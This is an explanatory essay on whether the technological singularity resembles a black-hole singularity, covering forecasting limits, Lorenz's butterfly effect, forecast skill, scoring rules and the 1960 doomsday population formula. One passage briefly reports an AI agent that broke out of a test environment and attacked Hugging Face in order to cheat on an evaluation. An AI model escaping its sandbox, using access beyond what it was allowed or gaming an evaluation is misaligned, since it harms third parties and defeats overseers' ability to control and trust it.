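Penrose derived his singularity from stated assumptions, so physicists who doubt the conclusion know which assumptions to challenge. Wall and Bousso could replace the assumption about energy and check whether the result still held. The technological singularity rests on Good's feedback argument, which leaves open how much each improvement helps with the next. In his 2005 slides, Vinge suggested that the effectiveness of the best possible software might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, in which case the feedback would fizzle out. If hardware power grew exponentially, as e^(gt) with growth rate g, what software can do would then improve only linearly, because the logarithm of e^(gt) is gt.

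People looking at the same machines disagree about whether the feedback has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that leaders of the field thought it had. Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, disagrees. He accepts that systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can improve algorithms used to train their own underlying language models. But he thinks improving components under human direction is radically different from a process that sustains itself. He compares the situation to the synthesis of life, where chemists have made many of the parts but not a working cell. This is a dispute about facts, and the development of AI systems may settle it fairly soon. Even if Klainerman is wrong, it would take a separate argument to show that nobody can predict what self-improving machines will lead to.

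The technological boundary is also much vaguer. The mass of a non-rotating black hole determines the exact radius of its horizon. Vinge allowed that the technological transition might take less than 100 hours or several years, and that in the slow case people might argue about when it began and ended.

People already disagree about whether the singularity has arrived. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Elon Musk replied to a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity". Brian Jackson, a research director at the firm Info-Tech, answered that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, which had not happened. Musk and Jackson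 could agree on what the models had done and still disagree about whether it was a singularity, because they defined the term differently.

### What exactly breaks down?

General relativity makes very accurate predictions, and physicists can tell from its equations where it stops working. Nobody has a comparable theory of society. The models that Vinge wrote "must be discarded" were rough extrapolations, and many of them would have failed anyway. This makes it hard to detect a failure caused by the transition itself. If a forecaster is usually wrong about conditions thirty years ahead, another wrong forecast after superhuman machines arrive does not show that the machines made any difference.

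Some apparent breakdowns also come from the choice of measure. *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* (2017) distinguishes singularities that mark the limit of a theory from those that are artefacts of coordinates, such as the division by zero at a black hole's horizon. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, constructs a similar artefact for intelligence. In his example, the only task is chess, perfect play counts as intelligence 1, and the best program improves steadily, with intelligence t at time t for t less than 1. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the program scores 1/(1 − t) at time t. This score goes to infinity as t approaches 1, although the change of measure does not alter the program's moves.

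Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 1 is not infinitely better than one at 0.999. Eden's example of IQ has a similar weakness. A test can't rank minds that all answer it perfectly, but a harder test might, so perfect scores don't show that those minds can't be measured.

### The view from outside and from inside

Hutter, a computer scientist, gives the most careful account of who would be inside the singularity and who would be outside it. The insiders are intelligent programs in a simulated society, and the outsiders are ordinary people whose thinking does not speed up.

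Hutter first imagines an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. For a while, outsiders can record what happens inside and play it back in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistical properties, such as those of heat. Hutter says that the process may then resemble "a black hole watched from a safe distance", and that outsiders may no longer connect it with intelligence. He supports this with the result from information theory that data compressed as far as possible look the same as random noise. A society that stores and sends everything efficiently might therefore look like noise to anyone without the key.

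The comparison with a distant black hole fails for an outward explosion, because there is no safe distance from which to watch. As the computers spread to more and more matter, outsiders compete with them for resources and probably lose. The outsiders can flee, but not for long if the expansion approaches the speed of light.

The view from inside is stranger. If all the extra computing power goes into running the simulated world faster, thoughts and surroundings speed up together and the inhabitants notice nothing. Only a window onto the outside would show them a change, because everything out there would seem to slow down. Suppose that their speed relative to ours is T/(T − t), so that it starts at 1 and becomes infinite at time T. The time they experience up to t is

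∫₀ᵗ T/(T − u) du = T ln(T/(T − t)),

which grows without limit as t approaches T. With T equal to ten years, they have lived through about 23 years after nine of ours, and about 69 when less than four days remain. They have an endless future, and all of it fits into our decade.

Hutter points out that this is the reverse of falling into a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the singularity in a finite time by her own watch, while a distant observer sees her slow down and never cross the horizon. In Hutter's case, the distant observer reaches the critical date in finite time, and the insiders never do. Hutter accepts that the physical laws of computation probably rule out an actual infinity, but a large speed-up would have the same effect for a while.

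His account supports a limit on understanding more than a limit on prediction. Outsiders who couldn't follow any conversation inside could still measure and forecast the heat, the power consumption and the rate of expansion. The argument from noise also applies only to messages and stored data, not to physical things the insiders build, such as a factory.

Kurzweil draws a more hopeful lesson from black holes. He says physicists can reach conclusions about the inside of one even though nobody has been there, and people can likewise say meaningful things about the world after the singularity. He adds that information may leak out of a black hole in its radiation, but this doesn't help forecasters because nothing comparable reaches us from the future.

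The main argument is sound but limited. Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have tested general relativity outside and have good grounds for thinking that it holds just past the horizon. A forecaster would likewise need regularities that hold throughout the transition. Physical limits are good candidates. Kurzweil estimates that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10⁴² calculations per second. If his physics is right, that ceiling applies however clever the designer is, but we can't infer from it what the computer would calculate. He also expects civilisation to reach 10⁶⁰ calculations per second by 2099. This figure depends on a trend continuing for most of a century, and trends, unlike laws of physics, may stop.

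### "We are past the event horizon"

The phrase appeared earlier in books about the future, and people have since used it to describe the present. In February 2025, Musk said that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity. In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

If Altman meant a limit on foresight, his essay soon contradicts it. He expects systems that can "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and perhaps robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027. He thinks the cost of intelligence will eventually fall close to the cost of electricity. He says people will still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. He does find it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, which is a modest version of the weak claim.

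The forecast for 2026 has held up well. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question that carries a Millennium Prize. But the forecast is worded too loosely for us to be certain that it came true. Klainerman distinguishes proving theorems from inventing the concepts behind them, and someone who wanted the second could say that the forecast has not yet been settled.

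Altman's sentence makes better sense if the horizon is a point of no return, which is how Klainerman reads it. Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, though in the essay he claims only a "larval version" of this. On either reading, the horizon is a stage in a process rather than a limit on what anyone can know.

*What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) stresses that the position of an event horizon depends on what falls in later, so nobody can locate it from the present alone. A point of no return in technology has the same property. If governments halted the most advanced AI research in 2030 and kept it halted, the world would turn out not to have passed that point in 2025. Altman's statement is therefore partly a forecast that nobody will turn back, although he puts it in the present tense. Hutter made a related point about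 a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but lacks the thrust. He thought that whether society is in that position depends on how much free will one attributes to it.

Altman also writes that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". That fits a large black hole, where a traveller notices nothing special at the horizon. *Spacetime Singularities* (2013) mentions holes so enormous that someone inside could survive for millions of years. But in both cases, an uneventful crossing is no evidence about what comes later. The traveller's path ends at the singularity, whereas Altman hopes to pass "smoothly" through superintelligence and carry on.

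Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has used a gentler image, "the foothills of the singularity", which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls safer. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus doubts that later generations will ever single out one moment as the singularity. The foothills image does not imply such a moment, and it leaves open the possibility of turning back, which a black hole's horizon does not.

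### A horizon that recedes

Kelly's main objection is that the singularity keeps moving. From any year on an exponential curve, the part just ahead looks almost vertical and the part behind looks flat. He calls the singularity a "traveling mirage" and thinks someone drawing the same graph in 1800 would have expected it at any moment.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that a quantity grows at a constant exponential rate g, and that people can't imagine a world in which it is F times larger than it is now. The unimaginable world is then always

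ln F / g

years away. If the quantity doubles every two years and the limit of imagination is a factor of a thousand, the distance is about 20 years, today and at every later date. This is like the horizon at sea, which limits what each observer can see and which no ship ever reaches. It is a horizon in the everyday sense, and a perfectly real limit, but there is no date at which anyone crosses it and no reason to single out one century. (If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the distance can shrink.)

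*The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, suggests that a black hole's horizon behaves in the same way, because it always appears further down to someone falling in. The dark region does stay ahead of the traveller, but she still crosses the horizon at a definite time on her own watch.

Kurzweil replied to Kelly that stretches of a curve that look the same can have very different consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand specialists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looks exactly the same on a logarithmic graph, but it changed daily life. This answers part of the objection. A fixed level, such as the ability of the best human engineers, does not recede, and machines can pass it on a particular date. But passing it need not bring the limit of foresight any closer. To show that it does, one would have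 to explain what happens to forecasts at that level of ability, which we can't infer from the shape of the curve.

Physicists can specify the assumptions under which general relativity fails and how near to the singularity this happens, and they still use the theory everywhere else. Readers could ask for the same details from anyone who says that prediction ends when machines surpass people: which models fail, for which quantities, and why at that point. The comparison with a black hole makes it tempting to skip these details, because it makes what is so far a conjecture seem as exact as a theorem.

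Vinge told Kelly, and repeated in 2005, that the best analogy for the singularity was the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. Unlike the comparison with black holes, this one involves no boundary and no equation that breaks down. The obstacle to prediction is the difference between one kind of mind and another.

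## In what ways can a forecast lose its meaning?

People who say that prediction breaks down can mean any of four things, each of which can happen without the others. A forecaster's model may give an infinite or undefined value, which is a fault in the model. Small errors may grow until the forecast is no better than a simple baseline, which depends partly on how unstable the world is and partly on how much the forecaster knows about it. The words in the question may stop applying to anything definite, so that even someone who knew every fact could not answer it. Or the question may have a good answer that nobody can check, because the people or institutions that would have settled it no longer exist.

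### Models that give infinity

Around 1900, classical physics predicted that a warm oven would give off an infinite amount of energy, because its formula for the radiation from hot objects makes the radiation more intense at shorter wavelengths, without limit. Real ovens give off a finite amount. Max Planck's formula multiplies the classical one by x/(eˣ − 1), where x is proportional to the frequency of the radiation and to a very small number h, now called Planck's constant. This factor is close to 1 at low frequencies and falls to zero at high frequencies fast enough to keep the total finite. Palmer (2024) points out in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that the infinity appears only if h is exactly zero.

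In a more recent example from weather research, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) took simple equations that imitate the atmosphere and ran them backwards from a known state. Running the equations backwards magnifies the small differences that friction and mixing smooth out as time runs forwards, so the calculated values soon grew without bound. The true earlier values were finite, because the forward run had passed through them. The researchers also trained a neural network to work backwards through real weather records, and it recovered the large-scale pattern with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days into the past.

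If a model gives infinity where an instrument would show an ordinary number, the model is being used outside the range in which it works. Nobody can take readings in the future, but a forecaster can check whether the infinity remains after adding something the model left out, such as friction or a limit on resources. Curves that reach infinity when fitted to population or economic growth need the same check. An infinite value is still informative, because it implies that something missing from the model must become important before that point.

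### Skill and the growth of errors

Most forecasts fail more gradually. Forecast skill measures how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline, such as the long-run average. If S is a forecaster's average score on a rule where lower is better, like the Brier score, and S₀ is the baseline's average score, then one common measure is

skill = 1 − S/S₀.

Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in some town. Someone who says "30 per cent" every day will average 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the Brier score. A forecaster who averages 0.14 has a skill of one third, because 0.14 is one third lower than 0.21. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1. The prediction horizon is how far ahead one can forecast before skill falls to 0.

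Skill falls because small errors grow. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially. An initial error δ₀ becomes about δ₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast is good enough until its error reaches some tolerance Δ, it lasts for a time T at which δ₀e^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

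If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times better make δ₀ a thousand times smaller and add ln(1,000)/λ, which is about 20 days. Another 20 days would require instruments a million times better than the original ones. The growth rate matters much more than the precision of the instruments. If errors doubled every four days, the first thousandfold improvement would add 40 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a doubling time of two to four days, based on the large atmospheric models of the time. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, added that growth slows as errors become large, and stops when the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a realistic state picked at random.

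A forecast that has reached this ceiling is worse than the baseline. If σ² is the variance of the weather around its average, a randomly picked state has a mean squared error of 2σ², because the guess and the outcome vary independently. Forecasting the average gives an error of σ². So a sensible forecaster moves the forecast towards the average for dates further ahead, and skill falls to zero without becoming negative.

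To test for this failure, forecasters check whether past forecasts made a given time ahead beat the baseline. They can also get an early warning by running a model from many slightly different starting states, typically about 50 according to Palmer. If the results spread as widely as the historical record, the model adds no information beyond that record. The spread varies from day to day, so some weather is predictable much further ahead than average.

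The atmosphere still reaches one definite state, but the forecaster can no longer predict which one. In Hawking's 2014 account of black holes, physicists lose information in the same way, by approximating a chaotic geometry with a smooth one.

### Lorenz's limit

Lorenz suggested in 1969 that atmospheric forecasts have a limit that better measurements cannot extend. The formula above has no such limit, although each extra day of forecast is harder to gain than the last. Lorenz proposed that in fluids with motions of many sizes, two almost identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *The real butterfly effect* reviews historical evidence that Lorenz meant this limit when he spoke of butterflies, and not the ordinary sensitivity of chaotic systems that "butterfly effect" now suggests.

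He starts from the fact that small motions change faster than large ones. Errors in the position and strength of a cyclone, about 1,000 kilometres across, double roughly every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. These scales interact, so errors in the eddies spread to the clouds and then to the cyclone.

Palmer explains the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats each box as uniform. Suppose that the observations are perfect and the model can forecast cyclones seven days ahead. The only errors come from whatever is smaller than a box. Halving the width of the boxes moves these errors down to smaller motions, but if errors there grow twice as fast, the improvement buys only half as much time as before, or 3.5 days. The next halving buys 1.75 days. Continuing for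 ever gives

(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 = 14 days.

The ratio of one half is only an illustration, and the true ratio depends on how the wind's energy is divided among motions of different sizes. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) sets out the calculation. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller motions, and E(k) the energy at that wavenumber. If the time that errors take to saturate at k depends only on these two quantities, it must be proportional to (k³E(k))^(−1/2), because no other combination has the units of time. For the spectrum that Lorenz thought relevant to the atmosphere, E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), so this time is proportional to k^(−2/3). Each halving in size then multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, and the whole series adds up to a finite time, about 2.7 times its first term.

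With a steeper spectrum, E(k) proportional to k^(−3), the time would be the same at every size. Each halving would extend the forecast by as much as the one before, without limit. Lorenz extrapolated this from shallower spectra. When Leung and colleagues simulated this case, the gains still shrank slowly, so a limit may exist even here.

Mathematicians have proved that for fluids moving in only two dimensions, the case Lorenz modelled, the error at any later time T is at most L(T) times the initial error, where L(T) is finite. By this argument there is no absolute limit, because a forecast can reach any T within a tolerance ε if the initial error is smaller than ε/L(T). Leung and colleagues reconcile this result with Lorenz's by examining what happens to the bound as a model includes smaller and smaller motions. If the spectrum is shallower than k^(−3), the bound no longer holds unless the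 model reaches the tiny scales at which viscosity smooths out the flow, and no practical model does.

In 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the forecasting limit was a strict mathematical property of the equations for three-dimensional fluids. He linked this question to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions. The two-dimensional case suggests that forecasters may face a limit in practice even if the equations don't impose a strict one.

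According to *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026), the logarithmic formula for how long a forecast lasts, T, holds only while both the initial error and the tolerance are extremely small. For a wind of 10 metres per second and turbulence that starts at a scale of about a kilometre, the paper's estimates imply that both must be less than about 6 centimetres per second. In that range, an error grows by a factor of e in about three thousandths of a second, so measurements ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about seven thousandths of a second. The random motion of molecules also starts to matter for very small errors. People can forecast the weather days ahead only because they tolerate much larger errors, which grow slowly. *Predictability* adds that λ, the rate of error growth in the formula, is an average over time, so even where the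 formula applies, particular forecasts will last longer or shorter than T.

### A test of the two-week limit

The two-week figure was never very exact. It comes from a 1966 estimate that errors double every five days, and later experiments with physics-based models gave limits between about 15 days and a little over 20.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) reported a much longer figure in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather six hours ahead and then uses its own output to forecast further. For 732 dates and times in 2020, they started with the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere, ran a forecast and compared it with what had happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it and ran the forecast again.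 They repeated this many times, first for two-day forecasts and then for longer ones.

The adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by 77 per cent in the worst case. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim did the calculation with greater numerical precision and fitted forecasts of up to 32 days. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, by the customary standard of a 0.6 correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal. They were measurably better than unadjusted forecasts until day 33. The average adjustment was about as large as the normal uncertainty in atmospheric measurements.

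Vonich and Hakim found starting states that led to good forecasts beyond two weeks, which should have been impossible if the two-week limit held for every starting state. But they had to know the outcome to find those states, and they say that nobody yet knows how to find them in advance. They were also adjusting millions of numbers, so the procedure could compensate for faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements.

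They checked for this by giving the adjusted states to a second network, Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, when GraphCast's had fallen by 62 per cent. Some of the difference may come from technical mismatches between the two networks, but much of the gain was evidently specific to GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by about as much. A better fit therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they accepted only those changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, the gap between the two networks' average improvements shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent.

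Another reason for caution is that networks like GraphCast lack the rapid growth of small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which take time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no rapid growth of small errors. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew almost as they do in physics-based models, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

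Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing growth differently. Because their forecasts followed the real atmosphere, they suspect that small-scale errors affect the large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought. They may be right, and their result is a good reason not to treat the two-week limit as a law of nature. It is much weaker evidence that anyone will forecast daily weather a month ahead, because their search used the weather that actually followed and relied on a network that seems less sensitive to small errors than the atmosphere is.

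### Horizons for different variables and baselines

Each variable in a forecast has its own prediction horizon. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015), in *Living with the butterfly effect*, measured horizons for forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013. They used a score that in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold, and compared the results with a baseline forecast drawn from past weather. The table gives the number of days after which forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometres up no longer clearly beat that baseline.

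| What the forecast covers | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-minute average, detail down to 170 km | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
| Two-day average, detail down to 170 km | 25 | 18 | 26 |
| Eight-day average, detail down to 170 km | over 28 | 25 | over 28 |
| 40-minute average, detail down to 3,000 km | over 32 | 23 | 26.5 |

Averages over longer times and larger areas are easier to predict because many of the small errors cancel out. Forecasts of monthly sea temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific can show skill up to a year ahead. These horizons are generous because Buizza and colleagues count any reliable improvement on the baseline as skill. They note that few people could use the tiny skill that remains near the end.

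The seasons can be predicted much further ahead than daily weather. Lorenz divided the weather into a periodic part, which anyone can extrapolate, and an irregular part, which becomes unpredictable far enough ahead. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January, next year and a hundred years from now.

Whether that counts as skill depends on the baseline. A forecast of a warm July does very well against the average for the whole year but adds nothing to the average for past Julys. Lorenz points out that anyone can make an "excellent forecast" for a century ahead by saying that the next ice age will not have begun, provided that the baseline is a very long-term average. Suppose that ice ages fill four fifths of the long-term record. The baseline then gives an 80 per cent chance of an ice age. If none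 comes, it gets a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better, while a forecaster who says 1 per cent gets 0.0001. Against a baseline that assumes things will stay as they are, the same forecast would show no skill.

Past the horizon, a forecaster can still use the baseline, which can contain a lot of knowledge. The record of past Julys rules out snowdrifts in London next July, but only because the climate will be similar. Lorenz warned that weather instruments have operated only between ice ages, so a formula that fits their readings well may be quite poor for an ice age. A technological transition could create the same difficulty, since every long-run average available to a forecaster would come from before the transition.

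The horizon for daily weather doesn't limit questions that don't concern the order of events. Lorenz's example was how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would affect the climate. The answer is a conditional forecast, which is a probability or estimate that assumes some other event. It doesn't require knowing the weather on a given day or whether the doubling will happen.

### Words that stop applying

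A definition can make a forecast meaningless even when nothing is uncertain. Lorenz noted that theorists often define climate by the statistics of the atmosphere over infinite time. Under that definition the climate can't change, so "climatic prediction and predictability become meaningless concepts". He avoided the problem by defining climate over a long but finite period.

A forecast can also lose its meaning because the world changes. In 1985 someone could have forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark in 2005, but by then Germany had replaced the mark with the euro. That forecast still had a clear answer, because governments had fixed the conversion at 1.95583 marks to the euro.

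If people could copy minds onto computers, "world population" would lose its meaning. Suppose that in 2100 there are 8 billion people with human bodies and 20 billion copies of human minds, half of them paused. The population would be 8 billion counting only bodies, 18 billion counting every running mind, and 28 billion counting the paused minds too. A 2026 forecast that the population would exceed 10 billion would be false on the first count and true on the other two. The forecaster did not choose between them because in 2026 they all gave the same number.

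"Employment" depends on similar assumptions. Under the usual international definition, a person is employed if they worked for pay or profit for at least one hour in a given week. It is unclear how to apply this to a copy of a person that does a year's work in an afternoon and is then deleted, especially if the original person receives the wages. Calculating an employment rate also requires the number of people of working age, and a copy has no obvious age.

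One test for this failure is to imagine giving two careful people a complete record of the outcome. If they agree on all the facts but still answer the question differently, the problem is in the question. More information would not help them, although it would help a forecaster who is uncertain about the facts. A question can be unclear even when the facts are certain. For example, someone in 2026 might foresee the 8 billion bodies and 20 billion copies exactly and still be unable to say whether the population will exceed 10 billion.

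A transition would also affect the meaning of some terms more than others. The arrival of copied minds would not change what "world electricity use in kilowatt-hours" or "the average temperature of the sea surface" means. Anyone who says that the future after a transition can't be described in present terms would have to show that terms like these lose their meaning too.

### Questions that nobody can settle

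The Bureau of Labor Statistics never published a US unemployment rate for October 2025 because that autumn's government shutdown prevented it from carrying out its household survey. "Unemployment" kept its usual meaning, and some proportion of the workforce was out of work that month. A forecast of the rate was therefore right or wrong, but nobody could check it against the usual source.

The extreme case is a forecast that humanity will die out by 2100. It has a clear meaning and could be true, but if it were, nobody would be left to confirm it. One can test a forecasting question by checking, for each outcome it allows, whether the person or institution meant to settle it would still exist and whether a reward for a correct forecast would still be worth having.

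If the answer is no for some outcomes, scoring rules stop rewarding honesty. Let q be the probability of extinction that a forecaster believes and p the one that she announces. If humanity survives, her Brier score is p². If it doesn't, nobody calculates a score. Her expected penalty is

(1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p is 0, whatever q may be. A forecaster who cares only about her score should announce that extinction is impossible.

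Betting markets have the same weakness, and it doesn't take a catastrophe to bring it out. Consider a contract that pays one dollar if some transition happens by a certain date. Let v be the value of a dollar to the buyer after the transition, compared with its value if the transition doesn't happen. This might be low because the buyer expects to be dead, or because she expects machines to make almost everything free. If she thinks the transition has probability q and would otherwise keep her money until the date, she breaks even at a price π for which qv(1 − π) = (1 − q)π. This gives

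π = qv / (qv + 1 − q).

When v is 1, the price equals the probability. If q is 30 per cent and v is one tenth, she will pay only about 4 cents, and anyone who read the price as a probability would underestimate q by a factor of about seven.

A record of settled questions can also mislead later readers. They will find that every forecast of human extinction by a given date was wrong, however high the risk was.

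## What does a growth curve that reaches infinity predict?

Some forecasts of a singularity are based on curves of population or economic output that reach infinity when extended into this century. The date at which such a curve becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity. The best-known example gave the date as 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

### Why some curves reach infinity

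Very fast growth is not enough to produce an infinity. Suppose that a population N grows at a constant rate a, so that

dN/dt = aN.

The solution is N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the population at the start. The population grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/a years, or about every 35 years at 2 per cent a year. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given date.

Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so that a is N/C for some constant C. Then

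dN/dt = N²/C.

This is hyperbolic growth, and it is easiest to solve for 1/N. The derivative of 1/N is −(1/N²) dN/dt, which here is simply −1/C. So 1/N falls in a straight line and must reach zero at some date t_s. Turning the line upside down gives

N = C/(t_s − t),

which is infinite at t_s. The doubling times also show why. The population doubles whenever half of the remaining time has gone. If 80 years remain, the next doublings take 40 years, 20 years, 10 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into the 80 years.

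The growth rate doesn't have to rise in full proportion to the population. As Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out, any positive power of N will do, however small. If dN/dt = rN^(1+δ) and the current growth rate is g, the time left is

1/(δg).

At 2 per cent growth, the curve reaches infinity in 50 years when δ is 1 and in 5,000 years when δ is 0.01. It never reaches infinity if δ is zero, which is the exponential case, or negative. Anyone who fits this formula to a growth rate that has been rising, even slightly, will therefore get a date for infinity.

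Hyperbolic growth can occur when two things each speed up the other's growth. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) uses F for the knowledge, technology and infrastructure that help people to survive. The relative growth rate of the population, N, is proportional to F, and the relative growth rate of F is proportional to N. If either stayed fixed, the other would grow only exponentially. When both grow, the population's relative growth rate equals N/C plus a constant, where C is also constant, and the added constant hardly matters once N is large. Good's intelligence explosion would have the same form if the relative growth rate of machines' ability rose in proportion to that ability.

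The formula is no use after t_s, because t_s − t is then negative and so is the population it predicts. Johansen and Sornette also give an example that breaks down while the population is still finite. If p = e^(tp), then p rises to about 2.72 at time t = 1/e, where its growth rate becomes infinite. After that, no real number p satisfies the equation.

### The 1960 forecast

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this kind of formula to the human population. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They knew that biologists usually assume the opposite, that growth slows as a population becomes crowded, and that this works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. But people can communicate and form coalitions. In the limit, the authors argued, humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population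 may be a stronger player. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, in proportion to N^(1/k), which gives

N = K/τ^k,

where τ is the number of years left before the infinite value.

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and tried to leave out any that merely copied another. The best fit had K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and a date of 2026.87 ± 5.50. So the formula was

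N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/τ^0.99,

which is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. It typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, which is impressive for a formula with three constants and nearly two thousand years to cover. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and the authors chose the 13th because it was von Foerster's birthday.

They claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They said they could predict it to within about ten, since they had to extend the evidence only 4 per cent in calendar time beyond the last observation. Over that period, however, the curve rose from a population of about three billion to infinity.

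They also ran the formula backwards, for fun. It gave a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the assumption about communication is meaningless that far back, but they did not look for a point in the future where it also becomes meaningless.

### What happened to the population

The table compares the formula with the actual population.

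| Date | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | about 5.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
| November 2025 | 179 | about 8.2 |

About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The margin of error, ± 5.50 years, doesn't explain the difference. Even if we move the infinite value to the latest date in that range, the middle of 2032, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026. The formula was wrong, and the margin only describes how precisely the data would fix the date if the formula were right.

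Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says that the formula held until the 1990s. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the historian Alan MacEachern similarly dates the first real trouble to about 1993. The totals in the table support them, but the match in 1993 is misleading because the real population had been larger than the formula predicted for more than three decades, and the formula's curve rose past it in about 1993.

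The predicted and actual growth rates had diverged much earlier. The formula's growth rate is 0.99/τ, which gives 1.7 per cent a year in 1970 and 2.9 per cent in 1993. The actual rate peaked at about 2.1 per cent around 1970. By 1993, when the formula's total was most accurate, the actual rate had fallen to roughly 1.5 per cent, so the formula's rate was nearly twice the actual rate.

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) tests the formula using growth rates from 206 population figures. If growth is hyperbolic, one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero at the singular date. The paper reports that this value fell in a straight line for about 290 years, on course to reach zero in 2026, but changed direction about six decades ago, within a few years of the 1960 paper. A forecaster who watched only the population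 totals could have kept trusting the formula for another thirty years.

### Were the authors joking?

The exact day was a joke, and MacEachern doubts that the authors believed humanity would end on it. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls the paper itself tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*. He says von Foerster wanted to show that fixed rules taken from past data can't predict a system that adapts, and that he also wanted people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources limited it.

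The second aim is plain in the paper. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional, stating that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". The paper then calls for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, as a thermostat holds a temperature. It puts the necessary cut in the birth rate at about half, to a little over two children per family, and mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means.

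The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but less fair to the paper, in which von Foerster and his coauthors discussed smaller families at some length. They thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to set up the control they wanted, a "peoplo-stat." In most countries, people have since had smaller families without anything like it.

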